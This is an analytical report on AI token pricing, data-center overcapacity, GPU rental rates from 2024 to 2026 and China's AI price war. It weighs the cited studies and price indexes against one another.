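# Overcapacity, AI price wars and the spread of AI capabilities

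## How capacity, cost and price are linked

AI companies charge for their models by the amount of text the models read and write, and prices have fallen steeply since late 2022. A model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million units of text in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Over the same years, these companies and the cloud firms that rent chips to them have spent heavily on new data centers, each trying not to end up with less computing capacity than its rivals.

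Each step in the common account of overcapacity, price wars and the spread of AI needs its own evidence. In that account, the industry has built more capacity than it can sell, the surplus drives prices down, and AI then reaches people it did not reach when it was expensive, including students and small firms but also fraudsters and competitors of the companies that paid for the research. However, prices can fall while every chip in the country is in use, and a lower price does not always change who uses a product or what they do with it.

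AI models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or eight novels of ordinary length. Sellers publish one price for a million input tokens (what the customer sends) and a higher one for a million output tokens (what the model generates). Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

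A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their frontier models (the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does) private, so customers can reach those models only through the owner or its partners. Makers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run the models. Companies known as hosts rent or buy chips, run models that others made, and sell the tokens. Two hosts of the same open-weight model sell nearly the same product, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect hosts' prices to carry little markup over the cost of the chips.

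### Fixed costs and the idle chip

Most of the cost of an AI data center comes before it serves any customers. A typical one-gigawatt center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. Spread over five years, a period chosen only for easy arithmetic, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating cost.

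Training is a fixed cost too. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives a range of $1 million to $400 million per model, and that money is gone whether the model then answers one question or a trillion. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, writes the total like this:

cost per token = training cost ÷ tokens served over the model's life + marginal cost

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request once the chips and the model exist, so it excludes training. A hypothetical model that costs $100 million to train and serves 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime has to recover $1 per million tokens for training alone. If it serves ten times as many, that falls to 10 cents. A popular model can therefore recover its training cost at prices that would be too low for an unpopular one.

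The two kinds of cost are linked, because a developer can spend more on training to get a model that costs less to run. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using ten to a hundred times more training compute cuts inference compute roughly tenfold.

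For a host, which usually pays nothing for training, one line covers most of the cost:

cost per million tokens = chip rent per hour ÷ (millions of tokens served per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of time a chip spends on paid work. The rent represents what the chip's owner has to recover for the chip, building, power and interest. In an illustrative case, a chip rents for $3 an hour and can serve 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour. At full use, the cost is $3 ÷ 7.2, or about $0.42 per million tokens. At half use, the same rent is spread over 3.6 million tokens, so the cost rises to about $0.83 per million. Real throughput varies a lot with model size and the number of requests the chip can process together.

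Suppose the host has signed a year's lease, its chip is busy half the time, and it charges $0.83 per million tokens, which just covers the rent. A new customer offers $0.20 per million tokens, less than a quarter of that cost, to fill the idle half. The host owes the $3 an hour whether or not the chip is busy, so it gains from any price above its marginal cost, which is the electricity and other costs that rise with use. If those come to $0.05 per million tokens, the host has $0.15 per million left toward the rent, and filling the idle half brings in an extra $0.54 an hour.

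If the host's existing customers also get the $0.20 price, revenue falls from $3.00 an hour to $1.44, even with the chip running at full capacity. Sellers therefore try to restrict their low prices, using discounts for jobs that can wait overnight, launch promotions, free tiers with limits, and long private contracts. These restrictions don't fully work, and a rival with idle chips will offer $0.20 to other sellers' customers. A price war occurs when rivals repeatedly cut prices to win or keep customers, beyond what falling costs explain. With enough idle chips, it can continue until prices are near marginal cost and no host earns enough to cover the lease.

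When a host's chips are full, it has to rent another chip to serve another customer, which raises the cost of the extra tokens from $0.05 to at least $0.42. Rent is also a marginal cost for a host that rents by the hour and can return chips, so that host has no reason to sell tokens for less than the rent. The rental company is then left with the idle chips and is tempted to cut its rents to get them rented again. A real surplus should therefore lower chip rents as well as token prices.

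### Overcapacity and its rival explanations

Overcapacity means more computing capacity than buyers want at prices that cover its full cost. Price matters here because buyers would take nearly any amount for free. Firms risk overcapacity because, on Xing's figures, a hit application can multiply demand tenfold within days, while a new data center takes 18 to 36 months to build. A firm that waits for customers before building will have to turn them away while it builds, so each firm builds for the customers it hopes to win. Together, firms can end up building for more customers than the whole market has.

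Falling prices alone are weak evidence that this has happened, because better chips and software would lower them too. In the formula, such improvements raise the number of tokens served per hour, and doubling that number cuts the $0.42 to $0.21 even if no chip is idle. Something like this is happening. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the price fall of 2024–25 to software.

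Subsidy is another possible explanation for low prices. Investors may cover the gap between price and cost while a company gains users, even if its chips are busy throughout. Xing conflates subsidy with surplus, claiming that providers with excess capacity have to sell below marginal cost to gain market share. Xing gives no data on utilization or costs, and excess capacity alone doesn't force providers to sell below marginal cost. A seller with idle chips gains from prices above marginal cost, but below it the seller loses money on each token and would do better to leave the chips idle. A firm that sells below marginal cost is spending its own or its investors' capital to gain something else, such as market share.

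Ordinary rivalry can also push prices down, even when every seller is short of capacity. A developer that charges $2 for tokens that cost it $0.42 can halve its price to keep a customer and still sell above cost. Du's example is the launch of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Both are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. Market power probably does explain much of the gap, but Du assumes, without showing it, that DeepSeek covered its own costs at $0.55.

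Data on chips and margins can separate these causes of falling token prices, but the prices alone can't. Overcapacity should leave chips idle and push their rental prices below the cost of owning them. Better software lowers token prices while chips stay busy. Subsidies lead to losses on serving models, and competition leads to thinner margins, perhaps with limits on how much each customer may use. According to Epoch's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, demand still exceeded supply. That counts against a general surplus at that date, though there could still have been a glut in an earlier year, in one country or in one type of chip.

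### List price, effective price, price per task

"The price of AI" can mean at least three things.

The list price is the published price per million tokens. It is easy to collect, but some customers pay a very different price. The effective price is what buyers pay per million tokens after discounts, caching and their choice of model. Caching matters most on long jobs, because the model rereads everything that came before at every step, and sellers charge much less for text their systems have already processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports token and cost shares for a set of software-repair tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. At the lowest setting for thinking effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill. Those shares imply that a cached token cost about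 a tenth as much as a fresh input token. Without the cache discount, the same work would have cost about 3.4 times as much.

Caching has a public price, but most enterprise contracts don't. Zhu (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence* that the public record doesn't show whether enterprise discounts have grown or shrunk. Invoice records, such as those of the corporate-card company Ramp, come closer to showing this.

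The price per task is what it costs to get one piece of work done. It depends on the token price, how many tokens the model uses, and how often it succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* defines this formally as the expected cost of one correct solution, which for repeated independent attempts is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. The success rate can easily outweigh the other two factors. In one software repair from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a model given only a description of the bug produced a working fix 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% of the time at high effort. At invented prices of 10 cents for a low-effort run and 20 cents for a high-effort run, a working fix would cost about 21 cents at low effort and 20 cents at high effort.

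### How far prices have fallen

No public data series tracks the effective price over several years. The long-running series track either list prices or list prices multiplied by the number of tokens that models use on a benchmark, a standard test with known answers.

Epoch AI's older series tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score at each date. From this series, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That summary is cautious, since the underlying rates of decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

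*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, introduced a data series that counts the number of tokens used as well as their price. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, the report used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and game puzzles. It found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter, which Epoch AI's headline gives as a 13-fold fall each year. In the report's example, OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The report also includes a much longer curve showing a more dramatic fall, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*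 notes that everything before 2023 on it is extrapolation.

Gundlach and colleagues ask nearly the same question with a regression. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied them by the tokens each model used on a benchmark, and fitted

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where the logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a given score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on a competition mathematics test (5.3 to 25.9). On a test of software repair the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data would also fit no fall at all. With every model included, and not just the best buys, the first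 two figures drop to 3.8 and 7.0.

Zhu's index fell far less, by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu built a single capability scale from 4,605 scores on dozens of benchmarks, matched it to the list prices of several hundred models, and estimated how the price of a given level of capability changed from month to month. Economists call this a hedonic index, and statistical agencies have used the method for computers.

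| Series | Period | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older series | April 2023 to March 2025 | A token from the cheapest model at a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | From 2023 | A benchmark question, from the cheapest model at a given score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark run, best buys only | 5-fold to 10-fold |
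| Zhu, hedonic index | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token at constant capability, across the models on sale | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, same models over time | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token from a model already on sale | 1.07-fold (7%) |

The last row probably describes what many customers experience. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at about the same price, or a small one that matches last year's large one. Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change for a proprietary model in their data. In Zhu's panel, the average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the entire fall in price relative to capability came from rising capability.

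### Why the figures disagree

Part of the gap between the older Epoch series and the others comes from the number of tokens models use per task. Newer models, especially reasoning models, write far more before they answer, so a price per token makes them look cheaper than they are. If the token price falls tenfold while the model uses five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are so much lower than Epoch's early ones.

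At the frontier, the increase in tokens used has more than offset the fall in their price. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The cost of reaching a fixed score still falls, but this year's best result costs more than last year's did when it was new. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods mainly teach models to make good use of longer outputs, which would leave a lasting burden of inference costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast, and that the data behind Ord's argument are thin. Part of the rising cost is also no loss to the customer. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* points out that a model may use more compute because it now does jobs that would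 have taken a person much longer. AI becomes a worse bargain only when it costs more, relative to a person, to do the same job.

Zhu's index also measures price per token, so tokens per task can't explain why it falls so slowly. (Zhu tried to build a price-per-task index as well, but had token counts from only one measurement, in summer 2026, and couldn't determine whether the price per task had risen or fallen.) The choice of models may explain the slow fall. Epoch follows the cheapest model that clears a bar, as if customers always switched immediately to a better deal, which they don't. Zhu counts every listing equally, including the ones nobody buys. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, a similar index fell about 7-fold in the year, and about 21-fold once Zhu weighted each model by the tokens that customers bought. The weighted result is close to those of the other studies, but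 the sample is small and comes from one marketplace. There is also evidence against this explanation, because prices still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the bar, when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed bar.

Estimates of how fast prices fall also depend on the period they cover. Half of the fall in Zhu's index happened in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Gundlach's data end before that flat period, and Epoch's go back to 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

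The cost of reaching a given capability falls fastest when the capability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Emberson and Roodman's finding that the cost of a score falls by about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Sustained for a year, those rates would cut the cost about 75-fold and 5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues see the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, with declines of 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Du finds that list prices fall quickly for cheap models and hardly at all for flagships, which looks like the opposite. But Du follows the prices of whatever currently counts as a flagship, not the price of a fixed score, and defines flagships partly as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens. A model that becomes cheap drops out of the category,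 so the definition produces some of that result.

All of these studies rely on benchmarks, and developers can train their models to do well on them. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale as possibly contaminated in this way. Leaving them out barely changed the ranking of the models but roughly halved the estimated fall under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments. Across all the treatments, the estimated fall ranges from 29% to 59% a year.

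I would not average these numbers, because each is roughly right for a different buyer. Prices have fallen several-fold a year, at least through 2025, for buyers who accept last year's quality and often switch suppliers. For buyers who stay with one model, the list price has barely moved. Those who insist on the best model available for every job may well pay more each year.

### What cheap AI is supposed to do

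Three claims about the effects of cheap AI depend on different prices from this list.

One view is that cheap AI mainly spreads benefits, because students, patients and small firms who could not have paid for expert help can now get something close to it. This depends on the effective price, which may be zero, and on whether money was the obstacle. According to the Hindustan Times article, cheaper capability does not guarantee lower prices for users or wider access, and a country also needs skills and infrastructure to turn AI into productivity.

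The second claim is that cheap AI increases misuse by giving fraudsters and hackers abilities that only skilled or well-funded people had before. Attackers care about the price per successful attempt at a fixed level of capability, which is the price that has fallen fastest. But it is unclear how often cost stopped attackers.

The third claim is that cheap AI erodes the lead in capability that safety-focused developers hold over rivals, and with it the income that pays for their safety work. Safety-focused developers here are companies that say they make sacrifices to reduce the risks of AI, though whether a given company deserves the label is disputed. The steep early fall in the cost of a new capability is consistent with this claim. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first developer to reach a capability can charge a premium only until competitors match it. The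 rising cost of record-setting performance is evidence against the claim if customers keep paying for the best model, since a developer that stays ahead would then have something to sell that its cheaper rivals don't.

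## AI chip rents, 2024 to 2026: was there overcapacity?

If the industry has built too much computing capacity, the rents of AI chips should show it. Most of these chips come from Nvidia. Its successive generations include the A100 (released in 2020), the H100 and H200 (Hopper), and the B200 and B300 (Blackwell). The chips' owners include large cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and smaller specialists known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave. These owners rent chips to AI developers, hosts and other businesses, charging per chip per hour.

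H100 rents fell from 2023 to October 2025 and then rose for most of 2026. In November 2026 some rents, mostly for Blackwell chips, fell again, and analysts disagree about what that means.

### Several prices for one chip

An hour on an H100 has no single market price. Most rentals by value are private contracts lasting months or years. For *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), SemiAnalysis surveyed more than 100 buyers and sellers to estimate the price of one-year contracts. Customers who want a chip for a few hours or days pay an on-demand price instead. The owner usually sets that price and leaves it unchanged for a long time, so when demand changes, the share of chips in use changes well before the price does.

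Posted prices can therefore stay flat during a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the history of a composite that combines prices gathered from cloud companies with the contract survey. The composite stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, while one-year contract rents rose almost 40% in the last five months of that period.

Two other companies, Ornn and Silicon Data, publish indexes that the press often quotes, but their price levels differ widely. Silicon Data had the B200 at just under $5 an hour at the start of 2026, and Ornn had it at $2.31 in early March, so only changes within one index mean much. Some of these companies also have an interest in the market they measure. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, Ornn brokers chip rentals, while Silicon Data does not. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals and sells research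 to investors.

### The fall of 2024 and 2025

SemiAnalysis's survey of one-year H100 contracts is the longest consistent record of rents. Each range below covers the middle half of the rents reported.

| Period | H100 rent per hour, one-year contract |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70 to $3.40 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50 to $3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90 to $2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45 to $1.95 |
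| January 2026 | $1.50 to $2.05 |
| April 2026 | $2.10 to $2.70 |

Between early 2024 and October 2025, the middle of the range of rents fell about 39%, from $2.80 to $1.70. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis called it a buyers' market, with many chip clouds competing for mostly the same customers. A year later, SemiAnalysis wrote that before late 2025 owners had far more chips on hand and cared most about keeping them busy, which is how sellers with idle chips would be expected to behave.

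But chips also lose value as better ones appear, even if every chip is in use. Blackwell chips do the same work for much less money, and most of the industry expected them to lower Hopper rents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". Some of the 39% is therefore ordinary aging, but the rent series alone can't show how much.

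Whether $1.70 an hour covered the full cost of an H100 also depends on how long the chip stays useful. Suppose an owner paid $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, and spends $0.50 an hour on power, space and staff. If the chip earns rent for six years, the purchase price comes to $0.67 an hour and the total to $1.17, so renting it at $1.70 makes a modest profit. If it earns rent for only three years, the total is $1.83 and the owner loses money. These figures are invented and leave out interest and idle hours.

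That is why investors argue about depreciation. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor portrayed in *The Big Short*, accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion for 2026 to 2028 by assuming that chips last five or six years. In August 2026, however, CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100 chips that runs into 2029, nine years after the A100 came out. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this partly to older data centers lacking the power and cooling for Blackwell racks, which means the A100s inside them aren't taking space that Blackwell chips could use. The contract is good evidence that some old chips will keep earning revenue, but weaker evidence about old chips in general.

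### Idle data centers in China

The clearest reports of idle capacity came from China. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that, by Chinese press estimates, up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Many of the new centers had been planned for training and were in remote provinces with cheap electricity, while demand was shifting toward inference, which works better close to users. The 80% figure is an upper estimate from the trade press and deserves some caution, but this kind of surplus is real. Chips can sit idle because they are in the wrong place or connected in the wrong way for the customers who want them.

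By September 2026 parts of the Chinese market were short of AI servers. The price-reporting firm SMM found that the top monthly rent for an H100 server in the Yangtze River Delta had passed 87,000 yuan for the first time. One customer had offered 100,000 yuan a month for a three-month rental and couldn't find a server. Rents for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, were still falling, so a national figure for idle capacity would not show the differences within the market.

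### The shortage of 2026

The price series disagree about the first quarter of 2026. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Ornn's rents for the H100 and B200 fell about 23% from their January level. SemiAnalysis reported that rents on one-year H100 contracts rose in the same months and that no on-demand H100s were left to rent from February. The contract series is probably the better guide to the quarter, because the contract market is much larger and renters were refusing to give up on-demand chips. Nothing published so far fully explains the gap.

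SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to both demand and supply. Demand jumped as customers took up coding agents, open-weight models, and image and video generation. Supply slowed because contract prices for some kinds of memory rose to four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra memory cost them, and some data center operators delayed or dropped their plans. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia also cited limits on electricity and chip manufacturing. By then, OpenAI had scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free chips for its main services.

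Prices of the newer chips rose fastest. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) noted in April that CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. On Ornn's index, the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. Tunguz found that the B200's price tended to jump around the release of major AI models, though the market was tightening throughout, which alone could explain some of the pattern.

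Schütte (2026), in *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?*, reports that the B200's rent then fell 31% in three weeks, from $6.11 on May 30 to $4.22 on June 21. He points to customers who had run out of money for AI. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by April and then capped spending per employee, and from June 15 Anthropic charged subscribers its full per-token prices for much of their use of agents. The fall began about two weeks before the Anthropic change, so that change can explain only the later part of it. Schütte also quotes Seoyoung Kim, a finance professor at Santa Clara University, who says that customers don't know how much computing they will need next year and suppliers don't know how many chips to order. Given that uncertainty, a three-week fall is weak evidence of a lasting surplus.

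Rents then rose again. By early August, the H100's hourly rent had risen from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3, and the B200's from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to Silicon Data's figures in UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Hospodářské noviny's *Neocloudové firmy oznámily delší životnost čipů pro AI* reports that CoreWeave and its rival Nebius had raised prices by 25% to 30% while their margins were already improving, which suggests that scarcity let them charge more. CoreWeave's customers had signed up for 4.2 gigawatts of computing power when the company had only 1.5 gigawatts running.

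Rents were higher still in October, but press reports gave two different sets of figures for the rise since the start of the year, both credited to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and to Ornn's data. Asianet Newsable reports rises of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. iXBT reports 54%, 111% and 143% for the same chips, and 9% for the A100.

a16z probably published two different measurements. Asianet Newsable adds that rents were 9% to 143% above the level they would have reached if each chip had lost value evenly over six years, and those are the lowest and highest figures on the iXBT list. So 54% is probably how far the H100's rent was above that level, and 35% is its rise since January. Silicon Data's index shows a rise of around 50% by August, so the true increase could be closer to 54%, but that index uses different sources. a16z also has a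 stake in the answer, since its crypto fund led Ornn's seed round in June.

### November 2026

On November 25 SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX, which owns large AI data centers and rents capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, had cut its prices for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that the price fell from between $15 and $15.50 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, a cut of 20% to 35%. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, and that SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, when Ornn's price for an H200 was $6.53. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has confirmed this, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says Anthropic is likely to keep renting from it and could want much more capacity.

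Rents elsewhere fell too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", and the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews relayed the details. Server suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery, and the B200's rent fell 8.8% on Ornn's index between November 8 and 24. An executive at an inference provider said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the host Featherless AI, had just signed leases of three to five years on two Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average.

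Multi-year rents appear to have fallen further than on-demand rents, but the larger of the multi-year figures comes from one unnamed executive, and Cheah's own contracts imply a fall about half as big. The rent on a five-year lease reflects what both sides expect chips to be worth over the whole term, including the years after Nvidia's next generation arrives, which doesn't matter to someone renting a B200 for an afternoon. If long-lease rents fell a lot and on-demand rents only a little, that would mean chip owners and renters expect chips to be plentiful later, even if they are fairly scarce now.

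One sign of a glut was a trading event for chip contracts hosted by Haight Street Compute, where 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had already leased. This is thin evidence, because the percentages count people rather than chips, and people with unwanted contracts have the most reason to attend. Burry warned that prices could fall further if the reports of large falls were true. In *The Pump Before the Dump*, the blogger Waters (2026) contrasts the SpaceX cut with Musk's claim to investors on October 20 that customers were chasing SpaceX for more capacity. Waters also cites a CNBC report that Microsoft was dropping some of its neocloud suppliers.

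New Street Research, an investment research firm, was much less worried by the SpaceX price cut. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), on a Vietnamese business site, reports the firm's view that SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices close to those Anthropic and Google already had. Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with processors, memory and other equipment. That is roughly $11.50 per chip per hour, within the new $10 to $12 range for small customers, which supports New Street's view. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and called the world's computing infrastructure severely underbuilt, though OpenAI gains when others build more of it.

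Later rental prices fit a pause better than a collapse. SemiAnalysis saw a slight rebound in the last days of November. In the week to November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the H100, H200 and B200 rose while the B300 fell, leaving the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. SpaceX had therefore been charging small customers far more than the market rate, and its cut brought its price back to about that rate.

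Some of the surplus may be local. CafeF reports that new US limits on shipping advanced chips and servers to certain countries have left excess capacity in some markets, notably in Asia. Those chips can't easily move to markets that are short of them.

A broader surplus could still develop fairly quickly. Anthropic and Google can cancel their contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and SpaceX plans to install more of Nvidia's next-generation chips in 2027. New Street expects SpaceX to almost double its spending on AI processors that year.

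### Did the surplus make tokens cheap?

The case for overcapacity is strongest in 2024 and 2025, when rents and token prices were both falling. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year H100 contracts fell from $2.35 in the second quarter of 2024 to about $1.73 in November 2025. With the same chip and software, that lowers the cost of a token about 1.4-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, which compounds to about 14-fold over nearly the same period.

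So cheaper rents account for a factor of 1.4 out of 14, leaving a factor of about 10. Fuller chips could explain some of it, since going from half use to full use would have halved the cost and left a factor of about 5. But nobody has published data showing that this happened, and the hosts with a reason to cut prices are those with idle chips. The H100's rent also understates hardware's contribution, because hosts that moved to Blackwell got more tokens for each dollar of rent.

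Some hosts with idle chips may have sold tokens for less than the chips' rent for a while, which would suggest overcapacity. But customers kept signing one-year H100 leases at around $1.70 an hour. Few hosts would do that if they expected tokens to earn only the cost of the power, unless their investors were willing to cover the losses.

Du uses growth accounting to estimate what caused the fall in token prices. The method measures how much of a change comes from inputs such as chips and assigns the rest to technology. Du attributes -0.9% of the fall in cost to chip hardware, meaning that hardware, as Du measures it, pushed costs up very slightly. Du attributes 103.7% to the unexplained remainder, which Du interprets as better software and model design.

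Software is probably the main cause, but Du's leftover can't establish that. The price records show what sellers charged, not what it cost them to serve the tokens. A seller can cut its price without using less hardware by accepting a thinner margin, spending investors' money or discounting idle chips, and the leftover includes those cuts along with the effect of software. Du also has no data on how many tokens customers bought, so it can't show whether chips were busy or idle when prices fell.

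Du also looks for a change in the trend of falling prices and finds one in May 2024. Du uses a Chow test, which splits the data at a given date and measures whether separate trend lines before and after fit much better than a single line. Du runs the test at every possible date and keeps the one with the highest F-statistic, 5.74, reporting a p-value of 0.005. That p-value is too low because it assumes May 2024 was chosen in advance. Picking the best of many dates makes a high F-statistic much more likely by chance, and the standard correction for this requires about 5.9 for significance at the 5% level. The evidence for a break is suggestive at best, and it rests on just 60 prices, 16 of them before the break.

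Du interprets the break as the point where competition replaced technology as the main force, because it coincides with the launches of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of DeepSeek-V2, priced at $0.14 per million input tokens. Those launches introduced new models as well as low prices, so a real break in May 2024 could equally have come from better technology.

The fall in AI prices in 2026 is harder to explain by overcapacity. Invoice data from Ramp show that the price businesses paid per token fell from March to September, but chip rents rose over the same months. If a surplus of chips had caused the fall, rents should have gone down too.

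Better software can lower the cost of serving a token even when chips are scarce and rents are rising. When the H100's rent goes from $2 to $3 an hour, each token costs 1.5 times as much to serve, if nothing else changes. But Epoch AI's figures for the year to November 2026 imply that each unit of computing capacity was doing about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. Together, the two changes lower the cost of a token by about 15%.

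The price businesses pay can also fall when they switch to cheaper models or use more caching, even if no seller cuts prices. Zhu's index, which was flat from January to July, suggests this happened. Thinner margins could also explain the fall, as could subsidies, which might grow during a shortage if developers cared more about keeping customers than about covering the higher rents.

Cheaper tokens may have pushed rents up. When AI work gets cheaper, customers find more uses for it, and the extra use can take more computing than the efficiency gains saved. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and UDN offers it as one explanation for the rising rents of older chips. If this is right, token prices would fall while rents rose, without any surplus of chips.

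The 2026 pattern doesn't rule out every link between capacity and price. A host that signed a long lease in 2025 was still paying that year's lower rent in September 2026. It could have sublet its chips at the new rent, as SemiAnalysis heard some renters were doing, so using them for cheap tokens meant giving up that income. But many companies wouldn't bother to sublet, or may not have the right to.

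Rents are also weak evidence about chips that never reach the rental market. Google and other large developers own many of their chips or lease them for four to five years. They build enough capacity for their busiest hours, so some of those chips may stand idle at night while renters elsewhere can't find any. If so, a discount for jobs that can wait would be a response to spare capacity, even in a year when the market as a whole had none.

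Finally, developers may cut prices because of capacity that doesn't exist yet. A company opening data centers in 2027 needs customers to fill them, and it could attract those customers by charging less in 2026, while chips are still scarce. The race to build would still be the cause of this subsidy, but chip rents in 2026 wouldn't reflect it.

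## China's price war, 2024 to 2026

Chinese AI companies have cut token prices in two waves, in 2024 and 2026, and prices rose in between. The first wave began in May 2024, when DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens. DeepSeek is a small company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Within about two weeks, much larger companies had undercut it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan, Alibaba cut one of its Qwen models to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

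In early 2025 the competition spread to consumers. DeepSeek's free chatbot app became a hit, and Baidu stopped charging a monthly fee for the best version of its Ernie chatbot.

### The cuts of spring 2026

DeepSeek released its flagship V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in April 2026. V4-Pro started at $3.48 per million output tokens, but DeepSeek soon offered a 75% discount that was supposed to end on May 31. Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* reported in May that the company had made the discount permanent. The new prices were $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens.

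At the time, OpenAI charged $5 for input and $30 for output on GPT-5.5, about 11 and 34 times DeepSeek V4-Pro's prices. V4-Pro clearly trailed GPT-5.5 in performance, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek makes its 75 percent discount permanent*, so some of the price gap reflects a difference in quality.

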